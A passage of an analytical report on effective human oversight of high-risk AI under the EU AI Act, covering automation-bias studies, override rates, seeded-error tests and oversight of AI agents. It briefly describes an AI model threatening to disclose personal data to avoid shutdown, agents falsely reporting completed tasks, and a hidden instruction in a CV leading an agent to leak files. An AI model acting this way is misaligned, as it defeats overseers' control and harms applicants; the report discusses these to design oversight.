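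In later simulations, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that withholding predictions helps when the person is better at the task than the AI, but that showing all of them is preferable when the AI is better. A provider would therefore need to know how well its customers' staff perform alone before deciding what to hide, and Article 14 does not require it to find out.

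### The 2024 meta-analysis and what followed

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* that pooled more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", summarises the results. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together led to losses in tasks that involved a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something. It also led to gains where people were better than the AI, and losses where the AI was better.

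Comparing a team with its better member sets a high standard. A doctor with AI help can improve a great deal and still do worse than the AI alone, so the finding does not mean that AI made people worse. The finding is also an average, and some teams do better than either member alone. In the knee study, the AI alone was right in 91% of readings and the clinicians alone in 87%, but together they reached 96%.

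The pattern is still a difficulty for Article 14. *Humanwashing* points out that better models may lead to worse joint results. If people add most where they outperform the system, their contribution should shrink as systems improve. Every study in the meta-analysis is older than the models companies use in late 2026. However, Article 14 does not protect average accuracy, so an overseer who slightly lowers a system's overall accuracy could still be worth having if the few errors they catch would have led to someone losing a job or a kidney.

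Research since then has tried to define what overseers should achieve. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three levels of ambition:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- **Error detection:** a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy:** a person corrects the wrong outputs and trusts the right ones so well that the two together beat either alone.

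The meta-analysis measured synergy, but the abilities listed in Article 14, such as stopping or overriding the system, mostly describe the other two. A system could therefore fail the meta-analysis's test and still allow the kind of oversight the Act describes. Gaube and colleagues also warn, citing a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, that in the worst case people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, while others wrongly believe that a human is in control.

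### What override rates show

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know which outputs were wrong, so they tend to count how often officials overrule the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Critics of human oversight often cite such figures as evidence of rubber-stamping.

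They may be right about Poland, but the rate alone cannot prove it. In the invented example below, three recruiters each check 1,000 recommendations and change 20 of them.

| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B | Recruiter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong ones corrected | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Right ones changed | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 9% | 0% |

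Recruiter A is excellent, B misses almost everything, and C only does harm. An authority that saw only the 2% could not tell them apart. In the knee study, a real case, clinicians went against the AI in only about 7% of the readings but still caught two thirds of its errors. Interpreting the Polish figure would require knowing how often the questionnaire put people in the wrong group.

A very low rate of changes is still a good reason to investigate. Once someone has estimated how many errors there are, the rate sets an upper limit on the share of them that was caught. If an independent check of a few hundred Polish files had found that 10% of the classifications were wrong, a clerk who changed fewer than 1% could not have caught more than a tenth of the errors.

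Override rates can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts research by Megan Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a new risk assessment tool and later drifted back towards their old habits. An evaluation in the first months would have suggested that the tool strongly influenced the judges, and a later one that it had little influence. Neither evaluation would have shown whether the judges were right to ignore the tool.

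### Where people do correct errors

Some field evidence is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database, an AI matching candidates to jobs, and a mixture of the two. It found that recruiters produced lists that were fairer between men and women than the AI's, and that lists became fairer the more the recruiters deliberated. The Parliament Magazine reports that experts in child welfare have also corrected erroneous algorithmic advice.

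The recruitment study supports time more directly than any other condition, although recruiters who deliberated longer may also have differed in other ways. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists lack of time, overreliance and a lack of the knowledge needed to challenge a recommendation among the main obstacles to oversight. Consistent with this, *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI that preselects job applicants, found that decisions were better when people verified the system's output more thoroughly. Having time makes thorough checking possible but does not guarantee it. In the knee study, less experienced clinicians used the AI to work faster, and those from outside sports medicine cut their reading time from 16 seconds per scan to nine.

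Independent information may matter even more. The knee clinicians could look at the scan and the patient's history, and without the AI they would have correctly diagnosed 77% of the cases it got wrong. A loan officer who sees only a score and a list of weights has no such independent evidence. The professionals in the Commission's experiment thought they contributed by judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. This is plausible where they meet the applicant, but it doesn't help someone who has only the same form as the system.

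Expertise helps in some tasks. The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. In the knee study, the AI influenced clinicians from outside sports medicine far more than specialists, both for better and for worse. But hiring experience did not protect people from a biased ranking. This may be because radiologists learn from cases with a known outcome, while recruiters seldom find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

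Feedback is therefore an obvious remedy, and the professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for it. They complained that they could not tell whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The longer report on that study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. This is sensible, but the researchers did not test it. Practice alone may do little, since the people who used a poor algorithm for several rounds did not learn to disregard it.

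Authority is the hardest condition to assess, because nearly every experiment lets participants ignore the AI freely. Participants didn't have to justify an override to a manager or explain why they were working more slowly. The Commission's interviews suggest that such pressures matter, since people who were free to depart from the AI still asked themselves what their employer would want. An employer that wants recruiters to correct discriminatory rankings may have to tell them so explicitly and accept the resulting delays.

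### From the laboratory to trained staff

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on controlled studies of artificial tasks, which leaves it disconnected from how oversight happens in workplaces. Trained staff might do better than the experiments suggest, because they know their field and their system, can ask a colleague, and are accountable for the result. In the knee study, clinicians judged one ligament on 200 scans in a row and never met a patient, whereas a surgeon about to operate would have more reason to check a scan again.

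Overseers might also do worse at work than in experiments. Experimenters include many wrong outputs because they need enough to measure: three in ten of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), commercial software raised at least one false alarm on half of the 20 brain scans. Participants who see an error every few minutes have a reason to stay alert, but a recruiter whose tool makes one serious mistake a week may have stopped looking by the time it appears. An experiment lasting an hour or two can't reproduce that.

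Small samples add to the uncertainty. The study by Kim and colleagues included nine radiologists, and the mammogram study averaged nine per experience group. Samples of this size can reveal a large effect but are too small to predict how the staff of a particular hospital will perform.

Most experiments also test one person looking at one output at a time, although organisations can divide the work. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital in which a radiologist corrects individual reports, developers watch for changes in the system's behaviour over weeks, and a compliance officer can require the developers to retrain the system. Dividing the work matters most for detecting discrimination. Each professional in the Commission's experiment made twelve choices, too few to notice that the system was putting women at a disadvantage. The researchers could see the pattern because they could compare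 more than 5,700 choices made with the generic AI.

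## How effective oversight could be tested

The AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems to be effective but prescribes no test for it. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a difficult trade-off between two ways to check compliance. Checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works. Empirical tests of overseers can show this, but they take a lot of time and money and have to suit the context.

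### From checklists to studies of overseers

While the Act was still a proposal, a project abstract in the database of FFG, Austria's research funding agency, described a checklist completed by developers as the only available way to assess human oversight. Later proposals are more detailed but often still rely on checklists. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls, which examine processes and documents, from tests, which measure how something performs. They list several tests for robustness, such as exposing a system to extreme loads, but all seven of their checks for human oversight are controls. One confirms that a person can take over the system at any time, and three check whether users can consent to the AI, adjust it or switch its features off.

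Punzi and colleagues ask providers of recruitment tools whether the user interface helps reduce automation bias and whether more than one person oversees each case. A provider could truthfully answer yes to both without knowing whether any recruiter has ever corrected a wrong score.

Checklists and templates find some faults with little effort, and sometimes faster than an experiment would. When Gaube and colleagues applied their documentation template to a hiring case, they noticed that two people formally shared the oversight, so each might leave it to the other.

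Several methods lie between a checklist and a full experiment. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), a report on a research seminar, suggests comparing a system's performance with and without oversight, and measuring how much the oversight costs. An employer can make this comparison without letting the ranking tool reject people unsupervised. It can record both the tool's output and the recruiter's final decision, then have someone else judge a random sample of each.

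| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Some days of paperwork | Whether anyone catches errors |
| Counting overrides in the logs | Little, if the logs exist | Which outputs were wrong |
| Planting known errors | Preparing the errors, and overseers' time | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
| Second readers for a sample of real decisions | Reading many cases twice | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |
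| Experiment comparing screens or time limits | Many participants and expert staff | Conditions in other workplaces |

### When oversight reduces errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise, to oversight. The theory separates the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from the readiness to intervene. A recruiter who simply becomes more suspicious will catch more wrong outputs but also change more right ones, so a test has to measure both effects.

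Suppose a system gives yes-or-no recommendations and a share p of them is wrong. The overseer corrects a share s of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and changes a share f of the right ones (the false override rate). Two kinds of error are left at the end, those the overseer missed and those the overseer introduced:

error rate after oversight = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

This is lower than p only if the overseer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means that ps must exceed (1 − p)f. Rearranged, the condition is:

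s/f > (1 − p)/p

If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the right-hand side is 95/5, or 19, so the overseer's catch rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate. The table shows an example with 1,000 recommendations and an overseer who catches 40% of the errors. All figures are invented.

| | 5% wrong, f = 3% | 5% wrong, f = 2% | 2% wrong, f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 | 20 |
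| Wrong ones corrected | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Right ones spoiled | 28.5 | 19 | 19.6 |
| Errors after oversight | 58.5 | 49 | 31.6 |

In the first case, the overseer wrongly changes only 3% of correct recommendations, yet total errors rise from 50 to about 58. If the overseer wrongly changed 2%, total errors would fall to 49, which would hardly justify the overseer's salary. The overseer in the last column is as good as the one in the second, but the system has improved, so oversight now adds errors. An employer that tested its recruiters once and then bought a better version of the tool could be relying on a result that no longer holds.

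The clinicians in the knee study met this condition. They caught about 67% of the AI's errors and wrongly changed under 1% of its correct answers. The ratio of the first rate to the second was more than 67, and they needed a ratio of only about 10.

The formula is accurate only if every correction is right. That is the case for yes-or-no answers, but a doctor who notices a wrong insulin dose may replace it with another wrong dose. If only three quarters of the corrections in the second column were right, the overseer would remove 15 errors instead of 20, and the total would be 54 instead of 49. A test that counts how often people object to wrong outputs, without checking whether their corrections are right, will therefore make oversight look better than it is.

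### When missed errors do more harm

The formula also gives all errors equal weight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, which can change the result. Suppose each error the overseer misses does five times as much harm as each correct output they spoil. In the first column of the table, the harm without oversight is 50 × 5 = 250 units. With oversight it is 30 × 5 + 28.5 = 178.5, so harm falls by 29% even though the number of errors rises. If a missed error does k times as much harm, oversight reduces harm when s/f > (1 − p)/(kp). For this overseer, that means k must be above about 1.4.

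A high k is plausible for a system whose typical error is to overlook a tumour, if doctors' unnecessary overrides mostly lead to an extra scan. It is harder to defend in recruitment, where a suitable applicant who gets no interview suffers the same loss whether the tool or the recruiter made the mistake. Testers should therefore record whether the tool or the human caused each error and what kind of wrong decision it led to.

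Choosing k requires a judgement about how much weight to give each party's interests, which experiments can't determine. A legal working group at the seminar likewise concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. If a company reports s, f and its chosen k separately, an authority can at least redo the calculation with a different k.

### Planting errors

In a seeded-error test, the tester mixes outputs known to be wrong with ordinary ones and counts how many of the wrong ones the overseer corrects. The "forced error" mode that AESIA recommends is one version. Data protection authorities have proposed similar tests for people who review automated decisions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), suggests recurring "mystery shopping", in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs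 to see whether reviewers detect them. The authority had developed its guidelines by the end of July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice.

The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also lists mystery shopping as an option. Its *Human review* describes a version in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. This could show whether they stand by a sound objection.

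The main strength of a seeded-error test is that the tester knows the right answers in advance. Its main weakness is sample size. If recruiters correct 20 of 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 40%, but chance alone gives it a margin of error. The usual approximation for a 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.14

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Cutting the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 370 planted errors. To keep errors at 5%, as in the example, the tester would have to hide them among 7,400 outputs, which would take almost 500 hours to review at four minutes each.

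Testing whether oversight reduces total errors is even harder. The overseer in the second column corrects 20 errors but makes 19 correct outputs wrong. That is a net reduction of one error per 1,000 outputs, with a margin of about eleven either way. A test of that size, which would already take 67 hours, could not show whether this overseer was useful or harmful.

These margins also assume that the answers are independent. If five recruiters each see ten planted errors, one careless recruiter can lower the overall result, so the real uncertainty is larger.

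A small test can still be enough to reveal very poor oversight. If recruiters correct only five of the 50 errors, their true catch rate is almost certainly below 25%.

### Rare errors and patterns

If a system makes one serious error in 1,000 outputs, an employer would have to examine about 50,000 real decisions to find 50 errors. Planting errors solves this problem but, like most experiments, makes errors more common than in normal use. A tester can keep planted errors rare by spreading them over several months, but then has to wait that long for a result.

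Planted errors also cover only the failures someone has thought of. A provider that knows its tool misreads scanned CVs can plant that error, but it will not plant one caused by a future update to the language model.

Some faults are visible only across many cases, such as a drop in the scores of everyone with a career break. A recruiter who sees two such applicants a week could pass every seeded-error test and never notice the drop. To test whether oversight catches this kind of fault, the provider would have to simulate several months of rankings, introduce the drop partway through and measure how long the person responsible for monitoring takes to report it. The seminar report mentions simulation and synthetic data as ways of testing oversight, and the seminar's participants planned a software toolkit for this purpose.

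### Outputs with no agreed right answer

To measure the catch rate, someone must decide which outputs were wrong, but experienced recruiters may disagree about whether a score of 61 is too low.

A tester could ask several experts and use only the cases on which they agree. The result would apply only to clear cases, which are probably easier than the ones recruiters struggle with. A tester could also check consistency by giving two groups of recruiters the same application and score, with a woman's name in one version and a man's in the other. If the recruiters change the score more often for one name, something is wrong, even if nobody knows what the right score was. This test can reveal discrimination but not whether the decisions are otherwise good.

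The Dutch Data Protection Authority also suggests regularly having reviewers make a decision without the algorithm. An employer could compare these decisions with the ones recruiters make after seeing a score. The difference would show how much the tool influences recruiters, but not whether it makes their decisions better or worse.

### Staff who know that someone is testing them

Recruiters who expect a test may look harder than usual, so an employer can tell them that it occasionally plants errors, but not when. Planting errors is fairly safe in recruitment, unlike in AESIA's example of insulin doses, if the applicants are invented and the employer removes them before making decisions.

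Testing can also make oversight worse. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring reviewers may discourage them from questioning an algorithm, and cites the Polish job centres whose clerks hardly ever changed the computer's classification. Their handbook stated that the system recorded every change. One adviser said that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct the classifications, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The authority recommends that organisations check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes. An employer should examine approvals as closely as overrides, because approving everything is otherwise the safest choice for a recruiter.

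Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective overseers need power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and intentions that fit their role. A seeded-error test in a quiet room mainly measures whether people can use the information in front of them. It is much weaker evidence of whether a recruiter will still make the effort when tired, or will want to when a manager is waiting for a shortlist.

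### Who could run the tests

The provider assesses a ranking tool before any customer's recruiters have used it, but it can still test how people oversee the tool. For example, it could hire thirty experienced recruiters, train them according to its own instructions and give them the full 80 minutes per vacancy. That would show whether the design makes effective oversight possible, which is what Article 14(1) requires. The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias may lead providers to run such tests.

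Such a test cannot show what happens at an employer that allows 30 minutes. Suppose the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the provider's recruiters catch 40% of the errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs. Errors then fall from 50 to 49. If hurried recruiters using the same tool and instructions catch only 15% of the errors and wrongly change the same share of correct outputs, errors rise to 61.5. Langer, Lazar and Baum see the difficulty of testing oversight as part of a broader shift from checking products to checking whole arrangements of people, technology and organisations.

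The employer is better placed to test its own staff, and the Dutch authority recommends doing so before launch to find out how much time reviewers need and what information they lack. But Article 26 does not expressly require a test. An employer also has a reason to avoid one, because a low catch rate, such as 15%, could be used against it in a later investigation. Small employers would struggle even if they were willing, because a firm that fills six posts a year cannot produce a meaningful sample.

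The provider could help by building the planted errors into the tool and collecting results from all its customers. Forty employers with ten planted errors each would yield 400 results, enough to estimate the average detection rate fairly precisely. That average could still hide wide differences between employers, and a provider that wants to sell the tool has little incentive to publish a low one. The ICO expects providers and deployers to keep separate human review processes, which makes it harder for either to rely on the other's assurances.

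Outside testers would be more independent. EU aviation rules, which govern the certification of airport baggage screeners, offer a partial precedent. CASRA's *X-Ray Competency assessment tests for X-ray screeners*, a page by a company that sells such tests, describes a standard set of images for official certification. Recruitment is harder to standardise because employers reasonably disagree about who is suitable for a job, whereas every airport needs its screeners to spot a gun. A shared test for recruiters would therefore have to concentrate on plain mistakes, such as misread CVs. For biometric systems, a notified body could plant false matches and check whether two people working separately reject them.

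Market surveillance authorities could check a few employers each year by repeating the provider's test with the employer's own staff and normal time limits. Articles 14 and 26 give them no basis for this until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that for now only contracts can settle whether the human fallback is real. An employer buying a ranking tool in 2026 can insist on seeing the provider's catch rate and false override rate, and the number of errors and recruiters on which they are based. It can also demand a new test after every major update, since Langer, Lazar and Baum list the timing of repeat tests as an unsolved problem.

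## Oversight of AI agents and systems built on general-purpose models

Articles 13 and 14 are easiest to apply to a system that has one stated purpose and gives a recommendation to a person who then decides. The invented ranking tool is such a system. Its provider can test it for that purpose and report the results in the instructions for use. A ranking doesn't affect any applicant until a recruiter acts on it, so the recruiter can disregard it without having to repair any damage.

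Article 14(4) refers to an "output" and to recommendations for human decisions, which suits this arrangement. But the Act's definition of an AI system also covers systems that make decisions and influence "physical or virtual environments". Some of these systems act too fast or too often for a person to check each output, and some carry out long sequences of actions. Others depend on a model that their provider did not build.

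### Approval, monitoring and later review

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* classifies human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing. The table applies the paper's distinctions to a version of the ranking tool that also sends rejection letters.

| Form of oversight | If the recruiter does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: the recruiter releases each letter | No letter goes out | The recruiter may click "confirm" without reading |
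| Monitoring: letters go out after an hour unless the recruiter stops them | Every letter goes out | The recruiter has to stay attentive while little goes wrong |
| Later review: the recruiter checks last month's letters | The letters have already gone out | It mostly improves future decisions |
| Limits set in advance: the tool may reject only applicants without a licence the job requires | The tool acts within the limit | The limit covers only situations someone foresaw |

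If the recruiter is ill for a day, every applicant has to wait under an approval system, but under monitoring the tool can reject them all without a human check. The two systems may look the same on screen except for whether the button reads "send" or "stop".

Article 14 requires prior human approval only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the choice between prior approval and later review depends on the provider's risk assessment. Later review can be enough unless irreversible outcomes would leave an unacceptable risk. Even where later review is enough, Article 14(4)(e) normally requires that someone be able to interrupt the system, so a company that only reads the logs once a month would struggle to comply.

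*Constitutive vs. Corrective* also argues that a person who approves outputs is not acting as an overseer, because the process cannot run without them. This does not fit Article 14 well, because paragraph 4(b) covers people who decide on the basis of recommendations, and paragraph 5 treats confirmation by two people as an oversight measure. The concern is still sound, since a recruiter under pressure to send the letters has a reason not to look for faults in them. Someone outside the process can check a sample of the letters instead.

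### Systems that are too fast or too busy

An AI system that disconnects part of a power grid within milliseconds of a fault acts too fast for anyone to approve or veto the disconnection, and waiting for a person could make the damage worse. Engineers can still set the thresholds in advance, look for unusual patterns and switch to conventional protection. Wojdyło's proposal to slow down systems that work too fast for people suits a recruitment tool, which can wait an hour, but not a system that has to protect a grid.

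High volume causes a different problem by making it impractical to review every decision. Suppose a bank's system decides 10,000 loan applications a day, 2% of them wrongly, and a proper review takes four minutes. Reviewing every decision would take 667 hours, or a working day for 83 people. One person can review 120 randomly chosen decisions a day and will on average see two or three of the 200 wrong ones, leaving the rest uncorrected.

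Over twenty working days, however, that reviewer will see about 48 wrong decisions. If most of them concern self-employed applicants, the bank has found a fault it can fix. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs. The bank could instead send the reviewer the cases closest to the cut-off, where a small error in the score changes the decision. The reviewer would probably catch more errors per hour, but the bank could no longer tell from those cases how often the system is wrong overall.

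Whether reviewing a sample satisfies Article 14 depends on the harm. Nearly 200 uncorrected refusals a day would be hard to reconcile with effective oversight, unless the system referred doubtful cases to staff before deciding, or applicants could quickly get a refusal reviewed. The GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions would also apply.

### What Article 14 means for an AI agent

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email and databases, with little human involvement between steps. The Act does not define agents, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that they meet the Act's definition of an AI system. An agent that screens CVs, ranks applicants and schedules interviews is high-risk for the same reason as the ranking tool.

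The European Commission's draft classification guidelines assess an agent's linked actions together. Under these guidelines, an all-purpose office agent would be high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses. A provider that did not exclude them would have to report accuracy and risks for every high-risk use it left open, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Few providers could do this, so most would have good reason to exclude such uses clearly. The draft does not explain how a person should interpret, reverse or stop an agent's actions.

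Suppose the ranking tool's provider turns it into an agent that reads fifty applications, invites ten people to interviews, books the rooms and rejects the other forty. It is unclear which "output" the recruiter must be able to interpret. The agent's closing report is short but may be wrong. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites research by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks although the state of the system contradicted them. A full log is more reliable but may run to hundreds of entries. A better review screen would list what the agent did, such as the letters sent and the interviews booked, using records from the mail server and calendar instead of the agent's own account.

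Accuracy is also harder to report in the instructions. If the agent takes 40 steps per vacancy, gets each one right 99% of the time and makes its errors independently, the share of vacancies it handles without any error is:

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

A provider could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy per step, but the employer needs to know that one vacancy in three contains a mistake, and how serious the mistakes are. *Regulating AI Agents* raises the more basic objection that accuracy requires a clear standard for a correct result, which many agents' tasks lack.

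"Reverse" is similarly ambiguous. The recruiter can restore an applicant's place in the database and apologize, but can't unsend a rejection, and the correction comes too late if the applicant has already accepted a worse job. Wojdyło's reading of Article 14(4)(d) sensibly requires that an overseer be able to intervene before an agent takes an action that can't be undone.

Stopping the agent can also leave tasks half finished. If the recruiter presses the stop button after 25 rejections, 15 people hear nothing, and some invitations may have gone out for rooms the agent had not yet booked. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that returning a system to a safe state may be impossible after irreversible actions. But Article 14(4)(e) requires the system to halt in a safe state, not to undo its earlier actions. For this agent, a safe state could mean that it starts no new actions, any helper agents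 stop too, and the recruiter receives a list of what is finished and what is not. The provider would have to design and test this for interruptions at different points.

*Regulating AI Agents* also questions whether emergency switches will work, because someone has to specify in advance which events trigger them. This objection applies to automatic switches, but a person can press a stop button in a situation nobody foresaw if they notice the problem in time.

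The stop control should also work without the agent's cooperation. In a simulation Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude learned from a company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore recommends enforcing limits outside the model. For the recruitment agent, the stop button could revoke its access to email and the calendar instead of sending it an instruction to stop.

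### What model suppliers must pass on

A provider that builds a tool on another company's model depends on that company for information its own tests cannot reveal. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises Article 53(1)(b) as requiring suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that integrate them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own obligations under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, which cover matters such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical integration but omit much of what the ranking tool's instructions need to include.

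| Needed for the ranking tool's instructions | Expressly listed in Annex XII? | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in ranking applicants | No | Test the tool on past applications |
| Performance by group | No | Compare results for different groups |
| Training data | Type, origin and selection methods, "where applicable" | Ask for more detail, or disclose the gap |
| Advance notice of a new model version | No | Require it in the contract |

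The wording suggests that a supplier's general duty goes beyond the list, because the list is a minimum and the information must enable the other company to comply. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this a catch-all obligation that arguably extends to some information about unfair outcomes, but argues that the disclosure rules are too vague to support close oversight of agents. A supplier could reasonably reply that it only has to help others understand its model, not every product built on it, since it cannot foresee all the risks that arise once someone connects the model to particular tools.

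Article 25(4) fills part of the gap by requiring a written agreement between provider and supplier. As amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, the provision expressly covers suppliers of AI models. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25. For the ranking tool, the agreement could require the supplier to report known weaknesses, such as obeying instructions hidden in documents, and to keep the old version available while the provider tests a new one.

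These rules do not fit freely available models well. Article 53(2) exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duty, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk (Steptoe, 2024). But the open-source exception in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models, so their suppliers apparently still need a written agreement with each provider of a high-risk system. A small software firm that downloads a model may have no contact with the developer, and so nobody to ask about problems it finds.

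Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to make up for weak duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a 2025 index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. If the ranking tool's provider cannot learn about a weakness from its supplier or find it through testing, the provider cannot warn employers, and their recruiters won't know to look for it.

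### Limits, approvals and automated monitors

One proposed remedy is to narrow what an agent may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She specifies what the agent may decline, what is confidential and when it must ask her, then later reads its logs and revises the rules. If she approved every reply, the agent would save her little time. If she relied on periodic reviews, it might disclose unpublished work before she checked.

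This can go wrong at each stage. She may leave out an important rule, the agent may misunderstand or break one, or she may overlook the breach in the logs. An agent can also handle each message as instructed and still damage the group's reputation by sending a series of curt refusals. A manager can ask a human assistant whether they understand why a rule matters and correct them if not, but an agent may give a good answer and still not act on it. The paper presents advance rules as an addition to live oversight. Rules alone would hardly satisfy Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use.

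Spain's data protection authority has endorsed a simpler limit, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes as the "rule of 2". Under this rule, an agent needs human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action that affects people. The recruitment agent does all three, since it reads documents from strangers, holds applicants' personal data and sends emails. A hidden instruction in one CV might cause it to forward other applicants' files. Removing its permission to send emails would prevent this leak, but the employer would lose much of the time saving it paid for.

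Another remedy is to require approval only for high-stakes steps. The recruitment agent could book rooms freely but hold all rejections until a recruiter approves them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that only actions that depend on a held step should wait. Because the agent can continue with its other work, the recruiter is under less pressure to approve quickly. But someone has to decide which steps are high-stakes, and harm can build up from steps that each look trivial. For example, if the agent offered parents slightly less convenient interview times at every vacancy, the recruiter would not be asked to approve any of those bookings.

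Companies can also use automated monitors that alert a person. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The overseer receives about 109 alerts, only nine of them genuine, and gets no alert for the tenth harmful action. At four minutes each, checking the alerts takes more than seven hours. One person could do this, but may soon stop taking alerts seriously when eleven out of twelve are false. The monitor may also miss the same problems the agent does, especially if both use the same model.

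An experiment by Anthropic shows that an AI agent's success in one workplace doesn't guarantee success in another. In 2025 Claude ran an office vending machine at a loss, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost. Anthropic tried again with better models and more oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at *The Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, the improvement in its offices can't be credited to the supervising agent alone.

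### If oversight is no longer possible

Some researchers doubt that people can oversee certain systems. *Regulating AI Agents* calls it naive to assume, as Article 14(4) does, that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing it is technically feasible. Gaube and colleagues also accept that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches the stricter conclusion that high-risk agents cannot currently go on sale in the EU if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. For example, a recruitment agent with a long-term memory might start to favour graduates of one university because recruiters have often praised them, although its provider changed nothing. If the provider cannot detect such drift, it cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did in the conformity assessment. The paper suggests saving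 regular snapshots of an agent's memory, tools and rules, and comparing the agent's behaviour with what the provider originally assessed.

The word "currently" is premature, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An agent sold before then could remain exempt unless its design changes significantly, and it is doubtful that drift the provider did not cause would count as such a change. Once the rules apply, however, the argument is strong. Article 14(1) makes no exception for systems that nobody can oversee, and a product that fails a safety requirement is unlawful even if the requirement is hard to meet.

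The main counterargument is that oversight need not mean control over every action. Article 14 makes the oversight measures depend on the system's autonomy and context, and the draft standard has a heading for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Banning the grid system because nobody can veto a disconnection could make the electricity supply less safe. The system's engineers can also define its permitted actions narrowly, test them thoroughly and observe the results.

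The case for such flexibility is weaker for the recruitment agent, because no employer needs to reject applicants within milliseconds. If the provider cannot make the agent's rejections reviewable, it can sell a version that drafts rejection letters for a recruiter to send.

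## The argument that procedural oversight is not substantive oversight

Procedural oversight means that the prescribed roles, documents and controls are in place, while substantive oversight means that overseers detect and correct harmful outputs. An inspector could quickly confirm that the ranking tool has an override control, that its instructions describe the oversight measures and that the employer has assigned a trained recruiter, without learning whether the recruiter has ever overridden the tool when it ranked a good applicant too low.

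Critics of human oversight rules say that the law mostly secures the procedural kind. Applied to the AI Act, their objections form an argument in five steps:

1. A company meets the Act by showing that it has the required roles, documents and controls.
2. All of these can exist while overseers correct few errors.
3. A system can therefore comply with the Act and still be unsafe.
4. The human reviewer makes the system look acceptable, so people question it less.
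5. When the system causes harm, the reviewer takes the blame.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) comes closest to making the whole argument, although it covers public-sector algorithms worldwide and was written when the Act was still a Commission proposal.

### Whether documents and controls are enough

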